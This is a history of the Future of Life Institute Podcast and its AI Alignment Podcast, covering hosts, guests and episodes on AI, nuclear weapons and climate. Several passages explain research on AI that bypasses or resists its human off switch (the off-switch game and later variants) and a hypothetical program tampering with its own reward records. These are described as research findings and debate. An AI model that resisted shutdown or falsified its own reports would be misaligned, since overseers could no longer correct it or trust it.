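# The Future of Life Institute Podcast and Lucas Perry's AI Alignment Podcast: a history

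## The institute and its podcast under Ariel Conn, 2015–2019

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is an interview programme about powerful technologies, the disasters they could cause and the good they could do. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, began releasing the interviews in December 2015. Ariel Conn hosted the show until 2019, Lucas Perry took over, and Gus Docker has hosted it since 2022. Perry also made a separate series, the AI Alignment Podcast, between 2018 and 2020. FLI released that series and two shorter ones on the same podcast feed.

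FLI was founded in 2014. The launch was reported by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, because CSER's founder, Jaan Tallinn, was one of FLI's five founding members. The institute's mission included "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future". In the description it supplies to podcast apps, FLI lists artificial intelligence, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change as sources of danger. It makes grants, does educational outreach, and lobbies the United Nations, the US government and the European Union. The terms "existential risk" and "AI alignment" come up constantly on the show. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future potential. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value.

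On the page for an early podcast episode, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016), FLI explained that one of its objectives was "to inspire discussion and a sharing of ideas", so it interviewed people who it thought would get its community talking. It added that the interviews did not necessarily represent its own views. Conn had argued for discussion more bluntly that January, writing in *The Nuclear Weapons Threat and the Political Campaigns* (2016) that nuclear weapons were as threatening as they were partly "because no one is talking about them". She was FLI's director of media and communications, so the podcast probably began as part of that job.

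### From stray interviews to a monthly show

The first two recordings accompanied articles that Conn wrote for FLI's website. On 18 December 2015, six days after the Paris climate talks ended, she spoke to Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. FLI released twelve minutes of audio on 22 December. *Were the Paris Climate Talks a Success?* (Conn, 2015) quotes Baum calling the agreement "probably about as good as we're going to get". He said the text was vague and carried no penalties largely because the American Senate was unlikely to ratify a real treaty, which would need 67 votes.

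The second recording, from 14 January 2016, appeared in the feed under what looks like its file name, "nuclear_interview_David_Wright". Wright worked on global security at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. He and Conn discussed hair-trigger alert, the policy of keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning, which leaves little time to check whether the warning is false. Wright also cited a finding by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff that the country could cut its arsenal from about 1,500 weapons to 1,000 and be just as safe.

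After six months without an episode, the feed resumed on 25 July 2016 with Conn, Baum and a seismologist discussing whether an earthquake could threaten all of humanity. In its episode notes, FLI compared the discussion to the television show *MythBusters* and explained that it was just for fun. FLI's *June 2018 Newsletter* (2018) dates Conn's monthly programme from that July, though the name took longer to settle, and she introduced the August episode as coming "from the FLI Audio Files". FLI released seven episodes in the second half of 2016 and twelve in 2017, usually in the last days of the month.

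By the end of September 2019, Conn's general show had released 45 items. In most of them she interviewed two people who worked on the same problem, which she called "our standard two-guest interview format" in FLI's *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018). Some guests came alone, often to discuss a book. Only five items ran longer than an hour, all of them after the middle of 2018. FLI edited the recordings and published transcripts, and at least at the start it tried to help newcomers follow the discussion. The page for the August 2016 episode has a long glossary that begins with "artificial intelligence" and compares reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, to training a dog.

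Each January Conn reviewed the past year's progress in AI with researchers. Her guests in 2017 were Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, who invented a widely used method for generating images, and FLI's own Richard Mallah. In January 2019 David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy explained why talk of "breakthroughs" can mislead. Each December she looked ahead, at first with FLI's staff. From 2017 those episodes used the phrase "existential hope". In *Planning for Existential Hope* (Conn, 2018), Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained it as the idea that the future may be grander than anyone expects, in contrast to existential risks, which threaten to cut the future short. For the 2018 edition Conn interviewed six people over several days and merged the conversations into a programme of just over two hours.

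### Guests and campaigns

The August 2016 episode was the first on the feed about AI. Conn (2016) had watched four White House symposia on the subject that summer and was puzzled by what she heard. Speakers insisted that only short-term problems deserved attention, but the research they described raised many concerns about control, transparency and bias, which looked to her like the long-term problems too. So she brought in Dario Amodei, who had just moved from Google Brain to OpenAI and was lead author of a new paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Conn introduced the question, and Baum conducted the interview.

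Amodei sorted the ways a learning system can go wrong into three groups. In the first, people give the system the wrong goal. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room has no reason to avoid knocking over a vase on the way, and a cleaning robot scored on how little dirt it sees might close its eyes. In the second, the goal is right but impractical to check every time. A robot that asked its owner about every object before throwing anything out would be useless, so it has to guess and may guess badly. In the third, the system does harm while it is still learning, like a child who touches a stove without knowing it can burn. Amodei had read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about machines smarter than people, and found them thought-provoking. For now, he preferred to study the kinds of system that engineers were already building, because he believed this would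 leave researchers better prepared if the more distant scenarios arrived. His approach gave Conn's hunch some support, since it showed that someone could work on the near problems without dismissing the far ones.

Nuclear weapons were different because FLI was campaigning against them. According to its *2016 Annual Report* (2017), FLI launched a nuclear divestment campaign at a conference at MIT in 2016. That September, Conn interviewed her colleague Lucas Perry, who was helping the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, divest from companies that make nuclear weapons. In February 2017, a month before the United Nations opened talks on a treaty to ban the weapons, she interviewed Beatrice Fihn, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, and Susi Snyder of the Dutch peace group PAX. In the second half of the 1 June episode, scientists, politicians and others explained why they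 supported the ban, including the congresswoman Barbara Lee and FLI's president, Max Tegmark. According to FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), 3,754 scientists, including 31 Nobel laureates, signed its open letter supporting the ban, and the UN adopted the treaty in 2017.

Conn gave similar treatment to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. She first covered them in an episode in November 2016. In July 2018 she spent two hours with six experts, including former Pentagon adviser Paul Scharre and two founders of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That year 244 organisations and 3,187 individuals signed FLI's pledge not to develop such weapons, according to its *2018 Annual Report* (2019). The April 2019 episode, *Why Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, made the hosts' support for a ban clear. Conn recorded it at a UN meeting where diplomats were discussing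 a ban, and all four guests argued for one. On the episode page, FLI added "many of our own" arguments and invited listeners to comment on which they found most convincing. This seems hard to reconcile with the disclaimer of 2016. Conn's episodes on AI research were mostly a place for asking questions, but those on weapons were often part of the campaign for a ban.

FLI's own people were also frequent guests. In August 2017 Tegmark came on to talk about his new book, *Life 3.0*. In the 34-minute episode, he and Conn discussed whether superhuman AI would arrive in their lifetimes, who, if anyone, should control it, and how people would find meaning if machines did all the work. The episode notes open with praise for the book from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Ray Kurzweil. Perry returned in February 2018 to talk about value alignment, two months before he started his own series on it.

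According to FLI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018), the podcast's two most popular episodes of 2018 were an interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees and an episode in which six experts discussed killer robots. Rees thought biotechnology was a greater risk than AI, but Conn's show had barely covered the subject. Biotechnology was the last of FLI's four risks to get its own episode, in November 2018, when Catherine Rhodes of CSER discussed the Chinese scientist who claimed to have edited the genes of human babies.

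Conn and Tegmark interviewed Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, in a conversation that FLI released in two parts on 28 February 2019. In the first, Meselson described the experiment in which he helped confirm how DNA copies itself, and his second career in disarmament. He was a key figure in persuading the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against biological warfare, and in creating the later convention that bans biological weapons altogether. The second part covered three of his investigations: an anthrax outbreak in Russia in 1979, the American use of herbicides in Vietnam, and "yellow rain", a disputed case from the early 1980s. The interview is the closest Conn's show came to history. It also bears on a question she had asked two campaigners in June 2017, about how a feared weapon comes to be banned, because Meselson had helped bring about the ban on biological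 weapons.

### Not Cool

In the spring of 2019, climate news began to overwhelm Conn. The UN's scientific panel was calling for huge changes by 2030, and each new study seemed worse than the last. She decided to talk to five or six climate scientists. As she recalled in FLI's *Not Cool Epilogue* (2019), she expected a quick project in May, perhaps running into June, and then one episode a week for part of the summer. She finished at the end of November, with 26 episodes and 31 guests.

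FLI gave listeners a slightly different reason. Its *Not Cool Prologue* (2019) says that AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons can look like problems for people with advanced degrees or high office, whereas anyone can start to reduce their own carbon footprint. The news kept getting worse while the solutions, "at least as reported, remain vague and elusive", so FLI wanted to hear from the scientists themselves. The podcast had already covered climate, and had in fact opened with it. In the general show's episode at the start of August 2019, two CSER researchers discussed whether it made sense to study the climate crisis as an existential threat. CSER also advertised the conversation in *Climate Crisis as an Existential Threat* (2019).

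*Not Cool* came out much more often than anything Conn had done before. FLI released a three-minute prologue and the first two episodes on 3 September 2019, then usually two episodes a week. Most had a single guest and lasted under 45 minutes. FLI published twelve items on the feed that September, including the general show and Perry's series, as many as in all of 2017.

Conn began with the psychologist John Cook, who studies climate misinformation, and the atmospheric physicist Joanna Haigh, who explained the basic science and its history. Later guests, including the mayor of Boulder, Colorado, discussed tipping points, carbon finance, ocean acidification, deforestation and armed conflict. Six co-authors shared two episodes about their long report on how machine learning could help with climate change. The first, at 86 minutes, was by far the longest of the series. Conn also spoke again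 with Alan Robock and Brian Toon, who in October 2016 had explained nuclear winter to her, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked out the sun. This time Robock talked about geoengineering, and Toon returned to nuclear winter as "the other climate change".

Over three months the emphasis moved away from the individual action that the prologue had promised. In episode 25, Mario Molina, who ran a climate group for winter sports enthusiasts, argued for holding corporations responsible before individuals. In the finale, on 26 November, the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes argued for trusting scientists, and the episode also covered individual versus structural change. Conn's epilogue the next day included both kinds of change. She promised to eat less meat, buy an electric bicycle and move her savings out of a credit union that supported fossil fuels. She also observed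 that she had wind-powered electricity and kerbside composting only because of decisions by her utility and her town. She thought that technical alternatives to most fossil fuels already existed and that what was lacking was political will.

The FLI website counts 27 episodes in the series, while the feed has 28 items: the 26 numbered interviews, a short prologue and a short epilogue. The website's count probably leaves out either the prologue or the epilogue, but the total doesn't show which.

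### Conn's departure

Conn's last episode of the general show came out on 30 September 2019, in the middle of *Not Cool*. It runs fifty minutes and has the usual two guests, in this case Dave Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce. Their book, *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, is about how to keep humanity fed after a global catastrophe, whereas most people in the field try to prevent one.

FLI announced the change a month later, on 1 November. Revathi Kumar, who wrote the notice (Kumar (2019), in *October, 2019 Newsletter*), offered "a huge thank you" to Conn for hosting the podcast "for the last several years". She wrote that Conn was "transitioning out of her role" and would pass the show to Perry, whom readers knew from the AI Alignment Podcast. Kumar did not say why Conn was leaving or what she would do next. Her only comment on the show's future was that FLI was excited and would "continue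 to evolve the series" to serve its listeners. Perry had already taken over as host with the October episode, released the day before.

Conn hosted *Not Cool* until it ended, seven interviews after the notice. She did not mention in the epilogue that she was leaving. She thanked her guests, asked listeners to keep supporting FLI, and said she still had questions about the climate crisis and looked forward to exploring them, "though likely in other formats".

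## The AI Alignment Podcast, 2018–2020

FLI did not say explicitly why it gave Perry his own series while Conn was still making her monthly programme. But two months before the AI Alignment Podcast started, Perry had explained what he thought was wrong with how people discussed alignment, and the new series closely reflected that criticism.

### The Long Beach workshop

In December 2017 FLI held a workshop on value alignment in Long Beach, California, with the Berggruen Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Perry and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI and a social psychologist by training, told Conn about it in FLI's *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry* (2018). Perry, whose background was in philosophy, said that people saw value alignment as "purely technical", a job for AI safety researchers alone, and that he had wanted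 to involve other disciplines. The participants could not agree even on the minimum conditions for safely deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Chita-Tegmark remembered a roboticist begging the "ethics people" to just say what to implement.

Perry divided the alignment problem into three parts. The technical part is how to build AI systems that do what people want. The ethical part is what people should want, or at least which futures they would be happy to live in. The governance part is how to coordinate, since anyone racing to build AGI first has a reason to cut corners on safety. Perry and two colleagues, Jessica Cussins and Richard Mallah, had drawn a large map of the concepts in each part. He hoped it would help engineers learn some moral philosophy and ethicists understand how machines learn preferences.

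Chita-Tegmark argued that the field needed psychology, which she thought it had largely ignored. Engineers hoped that AI could learn what people want from their feedback, but people often don't know what they want, or want several things that conflict. She and a friend had looked for university courses that covered both AI and its effects on society, and counted five or six worldwide.

Some of Perry's answers that day anticipated his choice of guests. When Conn asked whether anyone could ever solve value alignment, he said it depended on metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with whether moral claims can be true. When she asked what worried him most, he began with "s-risks", futures with astronomical amounts of suffering, possibly in conscious computer programs.

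### The first episode

Perry's first guest was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student at Berkeley. FLI's website dates the episode 4 April 2018, but the podcast feed dates it 25 April, perhaps because FLI added it there later. Perry introduced the episode, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), by promising conversations with technical and non-technical researchers about the "social, political, ethical, and technical" sides of creating beneficial AI. FLI used much the same description of the series for at least the next nine months. The meaning of "value-aligned" was itself an open question for the series. The episode page linked to the map.

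Unlike Conn, Perry mostly talked to one researcher at length, and FLI added links to the guest's work. He often asked guests to explain terms, but he still expected a lot of his listeners. Within minutes of starting, he had described inverse reinforcement learning as a means of "conquering descriptive ethics".

In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer supplies the goal, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning the program infers the goal from someone's behaviour. If a person walks to the same café every morning, the program may infer that they want coffee, and can then help them find some when the café is closed. Hadfield-Menell saw the method as a way to model behaviour by assuming that people pursue goals. But people also make mistakes, and a program that doesn't account for this will treat those mistakes as preferences.

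He had worked on a cooperative version with his supervisor Stuart Russell and others. In it, the human and the robot both try to satisfy the human's preferences, but only the human knows what they are. This gives the robot a reason to watch and learn, and the human a reason to teach. Perry asked what this meant for "corrigible" systems, which let people correct them or turn them off. Much of the answer came from a paper FLI had helped fund.

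### The off-switch game

A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being turned off, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, the robot is considering an action and moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or turn the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her.

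Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. A perfectly rational human knows which value is correct, and so allows the action if it is good and presses the switch if it is bad.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
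| Defer to a perfectly rational human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting, which is exactly the harm that the human prevents on average (0.4 × 10). In general, if *U* is the value of the action and π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows it, the gain from deferring is

Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. The subtracted term is the best the robot can do without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human this gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision is free information about what she wants, and free information can't hurt a robot that wants to help.

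The result weakens if the human can make mistakes, because her pressing the switch is then less reliable evidence that the action is bad. Suppose she makes the right choice with probability *p*, whatever the action is worth. Deferring now yields 6*p* for the good actions she allows, minus 4(1 − *p*) for the bad ones she lets through, or 10*p* − 4 in all. If she is right 90% of the time, deferring yields 5, and the robot should still wait. At 60% it yields 2, the same as acting at once, and below that the robot serves her better by ignoring her. The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the more reliable she must be for waiting to be worthwhile. If it is 95% sure, she must be right more than 95% of the time.

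The fixed error rate is a simplification, and *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) makes a similar one by giving the human a set probability of being rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake, but found the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability. Their example was a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

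On the podcast, Hadfield-Menell concluded that a robot that keeps learning about someone's preferences becomes more confident over time, which mathematically implies that it will gradually lose its reason to obey. In a later paper, he and his colleagues also found that a robot becomes overconfident and disobeys too often if its model leaves out some of the things people care about. He expected real designers to leave things out, and considered this a strong argument for building systems that listen to people, even though in theory obedience makes them less useful.

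Other researchers have since loosened the model's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives a solution for any belief and any pattern of human error. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the AI does, and found that an AI may then bypass even a perfectly rational human. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether her operating system is old or new. The AI knows only which system its code is meant for. If the AI always asks before running the code, the pair averages a payoff of 1. If it asks only about new-system code, which can crash an old machine, and runs old-system code without asking, which does little harm on a new one, they average 1.75. So the reassuring result of 2016 holds only if the human is well informed as well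 as rational, and people may find it hard to stay well informed about a very capable AI.

Perry kept returning to ethics in the interview, asking whether AI should only match human morality or eventually surpass it. In February he had told Conn that if AI became more moral than people, he wasn't sure there would be any point in keeping it under human control. Hadfield-Menell worried that in programming a system to surpass human morality he would be programming in his own beliefs. He preferred to first get right the "mundane" ethics of things that almost everyone agrees are wrong.

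### Philosophers and suffering

The next five episodes moved far from engineering. Kaj Sotala discussed astronomical suffering in June 2018, and Roman Yampolskiy discussed possible minds and simulated worlds in July. In August, Perry brought together Brian Tomasik, who wrote about reducing suffering, and David Pearce, who thinks humanity has a duty to abolish it in all sentient life. The notes for FLI's *The Metaethics of Joy, Suffering, and AI Alignment* list questions about moral realism, ending with what any of this "really" has to do with AI. Perry and the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill took up one possible answer in September. In FLI's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, they discussed how to approach alignment when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

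Peter Singer, best known for his work on animal ethics and global poverty, appeared in October to explain why he had changed his mind about moral truth. He recounts in FLI's *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer* (2018) that he had followed his Oxford teacher R. M. Hare, who held that moral judgments were a kind of command that the speaker must be willing to apply to everyone, including himself. Hare thought this requirement was part of the meaning of words such as "ought". Singer came to see a gap in the theory, since a selfish person could decline to use moral words, and Hare could not then call him irrational.

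Singer now thought that a few moral principles are true in roughly the way mathematics is, and that any being who can reason well enough could discover them, even in another galaxy. One is that the interests of one individual matter no more than the similar interests of another. Perry objected that such principles might only feel self-evident because of evolution. Singer agreed that evolution explains many moral reactions, such as disgust at incest even when it harms nobody. But he couldn't see why evolution would make people give equal weight to strangers' interests, since that seems bad for survival. Thinkers in many cultures had still arrived at something like this idea, and he took that as a sign that they had used reason to reach it, though he said he was far from certain. Culture might also explain it, since large societies depend on strangers treating each other decently.

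After the interview, Perry recorded a short epilogue on what this could mean for AI. If Singer is right, a system that learns only from human behaviour will pick up the views of half-rational beings, while a fully rational one might find the moral truths by itself. Perry wondered what such a machine could tell people to make them trust it. He didn't expect philosophers to settle these questions before AGI arrived, so he hoped for a modestly aligned system that would let humanity "pull the brakes" and think.

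In the introduction he had defended spending so much time on moral philosophy, which he found "rather neglected" in discussions of alignment. He also said he hoped to shift to strategy and technical interviews.

### The technical surveys and governance

In December 2018 Rohin Shah, another Berkeley doctoral student, discussed the limits of inverse reinforcement learning, and in January 2019 Hadfield-Menell returned for an interview recorded at an FLI conference in Puerto Rico. In March Geoffrey Irving explained debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue and a human judges which is right. Later guests included Stuart Armstrong, Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* had just come out, Jan Leike of DeepMind, and Evan Hubinger. Perry continued to cover philosophy alongside these technical interviews. In May 2019 he spoke to Mike Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson of the Qualia Research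 Institute, a group that studies consciousness, and Gómez Emilsson returned with Pearce in January 2020.

In April 2019 Shah returned to survey the whole field in two episodes, each over an hour long. He read and summarised new research every week for his *Alignment Newsletter*, so he was well placed to compare the research groups. In FLI's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*, he warned that anything he said about groups other than his own would probably be somewhat wrong. He also said that no complete overview existed, and that the closest were this podcast and a talk he had given at FLI's conference.

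Shah explained that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted to understand intelligence before anyone built a superhuman version of it. If a system is far smarter than its makers, they may learn little about it from experiments on weaker systems, and MIRI wanted guarantees close to mathematical proof. One obstacle is that theories of AI treat an agent as sharply separate from its surroundings, which real agents aren't. Shah imagined a program designed to maximize a bank balance. If it became clever enough to learn that it was a program, it might edit the balance stored in its own memory or feed itself false reports of huge profits.

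Most researchers at Shah's own centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and many at OpenAI and DeepMind took a more direct approach, trying to make present-day systems do what people want and improving the methods step by step. Shah admitted that nobody claimed these methods would work on a superintelligence. He was most excited by corrigibility, which he explained as an AI trying to help even when it gets things wrong. Such a system might buy someone apples when they wanted oranges, but only because it thought they wanted apples. He was less hopeful about limiting how much an AI may change the world, since much of what people want from it would change the world a great deal.

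Shah also disagreed with Eric Drexler, who expected AI to develop as a collection of narrow services rather than a single general agent. Shah thought the services would probably come first. But in speech and image recognition, single large networks had outperformed earlier systems that combined several hand-built parts, and he expected the same to happen again. He said Drexler would reply that this holds for narrow tasks, but that separate systems lose little by working separately on broad ones. Neither side had much direct evidence in 2019, and Shah repeatedly stressed his uncertainty.

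A year later Perry invited Shah back with Buck Shlegeris, a fellow researcher, because "much has happened in the past twelve months" (FLI, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, 2020). They talked for two hours and 21 minutes. This time the subjects included how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe and when AGI might arrive.

Governance came last and got the least time. Perry had named it as one of the three parts of the problem in February 2018, but the first episode plainly about it, with Jade Leung, came out in July 2019, according to FLI's archive. Jeffrey Ding discussed China's AI ambitions in August, Wendell Wallach covered machine ethics and governance in November, and in February 2020 Nicolas Moës and Jared Brown argued that current AI policy matters in the long term. Perry's own interests seem to have determined how much time each of the three parts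 got.

### Reception and a neighbouring show

There is little evidence of what listeners thought. Perry asked them to fill in a three-minute questionnaire in his introduction to the April 2019 survey of the field, but FLI does not seem to have published the answers. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Featured on AI Alignment Podcast* (2018) advertised Shah's first appearance and wrongly credited the series to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

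The best evidence of interest comes from researchers. The April 2020 episode also appeared, with a transcript, on LessWrong, a forum where many of them discuss alignment. Both guests were pessimistic about "impact measures", which penalise an AI for changing the world too much, and Shlegeris couldn't see how they would work for very powerful systems. A researcher who developed such measures commented on the forum that he couldn't either, but that he found the work exciting for other reasons. In this case the podcast had become part of a debate among specialists, a narrower audience than the broad, interdisciplinary one Perry had wanted in 2018.

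In December 2020, the year the AI Alignment Podcast ended as a separate series, Daniel Filan launched another show for specialists, *AXRP*, the AI X-risk Research Podcast. Filan describes it as conversations with researchers about their papers, including why they wrote them and how the work might reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. There is no sign that one show led to the other. Perry's first interview covered four papers and then moved on to metaethics, factory farming and who should control a superintelligence. Filan's interviews usually stay with a single paper or line of research, which leaves more time for the details of a result like the off-switch game, but Singer would be hard to fit into that format. By February 2026 Filan had reached episode 49, a two-and-a-half-hour interview on how computer programs that can read each other's code might learn to cooperate.

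## One show under Lucas Perry, 2019–2022

Perry took over the general show on 31 October 2019 and at first planned to keep it separate from his AI Alignment Podcast, which would continue as before. In the introduction to FLI's *Cosmological Koans* (2019), he told listeners that Conn was leaving and that he would host "the main FLI podcast from here on out". The main show would cover existential risk broadly, including biotechnology and climate change as well as AI.

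The episode fitted neither show well. Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist and co-founder of FLI, had written a book that explains physics through Zen-style riddles. He and Perry discussed how quantum mechanics gives the observer a central role in physics but leaves unclear what counts as an observer, and whether Buddhist introspection can add anything to science. Perry admitted the conversation was "different from the usual topics of the podcast", but said talks like it helped him live an examined life.

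### How two series became one

For about six months Perry more or less alternated between the two names. FLI still described them as separate series in its review of the year, *FLI December 2019 Newsletter* (2020). But the subjects had begun to cross over. In February 2020 Cullen O'Keefe explained the Windfall Clause, a plan for sharing the wealth that advanced AI might create, on the FLI Podcast. The next month Paul Scharre returned to talk about autonomous weapons, one of Conn's regular subjects, and FLI put him on the AI Alignment Podcast.

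FLI then dropped the podcasts' names from episode titles. It last used "AIAP" in the title of the survey of the field with Shah and Shlegeris on 15 April 2020, and "FLI Podcast" in that of an interview with the geneticist George Church on 15 May. From 1 June, when the writer Sam Harris was the guest, the titles gave only the guest and the subject.

After the series lost its label, FLI still called the show the AI Alignment Podcast in the notes for five more episodes. These were one with Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell in June, one with Evan Hubinger in July, one with Peter Railton in August, and separate episodes with Iason Gabriel and Andrew Critch in September. Perry also welcomed listeners to the AI Alignment Podcast at the start of the June episode, then referred to the Harris episode, which had come out under the other name, as "our last episode". Under either name, listeners had to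 search for "Future of Life" to subscribe.

The alignment series probably ended in September 2020 with the interview with Critch. FLI's website dates the series to 2018–2020 and counts 29 episodes, which matches the 24 released up to April 2020 plus the five that followed, ending with Critch. FLI tags only 18 episodes on its newer podcast site, but the last of those is also the Critch interview. The eleven untagged episodes include the interviews with Singer, Irving and Leung, so the tagging looks unfinished. The page for the general show in FLI's archive, *Our content*, omits all five late alignment episodes, which suggests that FLI still filed them separately. This evidence is imperfect, because the page also omits two episodes unrelated to alignment.

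Some accounts say the AI Alignment Podcast ended in 2021, perhaps because Perry still mentioned both shows that January. In FLI's *Max Tegmark and the FLI Team on 2020 and Existential Risk Reduction* (2021), he said he had valued "hosting the FLI Podcast and AI Alignment Podcast", and did not say that either was ending. Neither he nor FLI seems to have announced or explained the merger. The most likely reason is that a second name served little purpose once one person hosted both shows on one feed. When Shah, a regular on the old series, came back in November 2021 to discuss AGI safety, FLI didn't mention the AI Alignment Podcast in the episode notes.

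### Longer interviews, more subjects

Perry kept the format of his alignment series. Few of Conn's episodes ran longer than an hour, but all 19 that FLI released between mid-March and mid-December 2020 did. Most of the 19 had a single guest. FLI listed the questions with timestamps, offered some interviews on video, and ended the episode notes with an appeal for donations.

The guests became better known. On the last day of 2019, Perry interviewed the historian Yuval Noah Harari together with Tegmark about consciousness, morality, myth and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Three months later, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord discussed *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, including his estimates of how likely each risk is. A week after that, FLI released a special episode on COVID-19, in which Aguirre and FLI's Emilia Javorsky talked about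 why people find it hard to act on dangers that are unlikely but would do great harm. They also discussed predictions about the virus made by users of Metaculus, Aguirre's forecasting site. In June, Harris discussed global poverty, factory farming, AGI and whether machines that can suffer might be the next moral catastrophe.

Other episodes were very different from anything Conn had done. Sam Barker, a Berlin music producer, contributed a guest mix and talked about the album he had based on David Pearce's writing. Maria Arpa taught nonviolent communication and included an exercise. Stephen Batchelor, a former monk who teaches a secular form of Buddhism, discussed the human traits that make extinction more likely. He also talked about the dangers of a "problem solving mindset" and how people working on existential risk could do better. In 2021 Perry interviewed Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders.

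Perry explained some of this in January 2021, saying that neither the public nor governments understood existential risk even in simple terms, and that bigger names could bring in a wider audience. The podcast had grown by 23% in 2020, to about 300,000 listens. The wish for a wider audience explains the choice of Harari and Harris, but hardly explains a 72-minute conversation on nonviolent communication. When he took over the show, however, Perry had promised to cover the wise use of technology as well as the technology itself, and FLI's notes for Batchelor's episode mention "growing the wisdom with which to manage technologies". He probably saw these conversations as part of the same subject. They also matched his own interests, as the philosophers of 2018 had.

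### Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell

Perry usually interviewed people who already took the risks of AI seriously, but the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker was an exception. In the almost two-hour episode *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020), the guests argue for about forty minutes over whether AI could destroy humanity, and Perry mostly stays out of the argument.

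In the first hour, Pinker and Russell agreed that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, would not produce general intelligence by itself. Russell said that a child can learn what a giraffe is from one crude picture, while a network needs thousands or millions. Pinker complained that if he asked for fast-food restaurants other than McDonald's, he got a list of McDonald's. Russell said "I just smile" about proposals to overtake human intelligence by making networks a thousand times larger. This part of the conversation has aged badly. Companies have since built language models largely by scaling up deep learning, and these models easily handle Pinker's question. Their success also weakens one of Pinker's reasons for doubting superintelligence, that an AI would need millions of solved examples before it could tackle a problem like cancer.

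Pinker also objected that the word "superintelligence" could often be replaced with "magic". He did not believe that intelligence is a single quantity that increases from squirrels to humans and beyond. Russell agreed that there was no single scale, since chimpanzees are better than people at remembering strings of digits, but he pointed out that this doesn't help them much. He preferred to start from the game of Go, in which machines already beat everyone. A Go program has complete information about the board and the rules, and only a few hundred legal moves to choose from. None of these advantages exist in real life, but researchers are trying to build systems that can do without them, one by one. If they succeed, machines could outplan generals and chief executives as they already outplay Go players. Russell expected this by the end of the century, a later date than most of his colleagues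 gave.

Pinker thought that people who feared such a machine would seek power were confusing intelligence with dominance. In his view, the two go together in humans because evolution rewarded winning, but a machine has whatever goals its designers give it. It doesn't have to protect itself either, just as his iPhone doesn't object when he drops it in a toilet. He was also unconvinced by stories in which an AI pursues a harmless-sounding goal and ends up turning people into paperclips, or giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. He thought engineers would have to be idiots to give a machine one vague goal and control of the planet without testing it, and that a machine that behaved like that would not be intelligent.

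Russell replied that no serious thinker was worried about a will to dominate. His concern was the standard way of building AI, in which engineers write down an objective and the machine optimises it. Adding more goals doesn't solve the problem, because any list of goals amounts to a ranking of possible futures, and people will always leave something out. Nobody would think to list the colour of the sky, for example, because nobody is proposing to change it. But if changing something unlisted helps even slightly with a listed goal, the machine will change it, typically to an extreme. Money and computing power help with almost any list of goals, so a machine could seek them without wanting to dominate anyone.

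Pinker's position seems inconsistent with David Hume's view that reason can't choose its own goals, which he had endorsed earlier in the conversation. On Hume's view, a machine could be extremely good at achieving the wrong thing, and calling it unintelligent would not make it safer. Pinker made a stronger point when he asked who would give a machine that much power before testing it. Russell answered that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault in the circuit that did them. To test a superhuman planner, engineers would need to simulate everything it might do in the world. Pinker replied that a world too complicated to simulate would also be too complicated for the machine to master, except through slow experiments.

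Russell's alternative was a machine that knows it is unsure what people want, which is the idea behind the off-switch game. He admitted that such a machine would have problems too, because people's preferences change and the machine might change them to suit itself.

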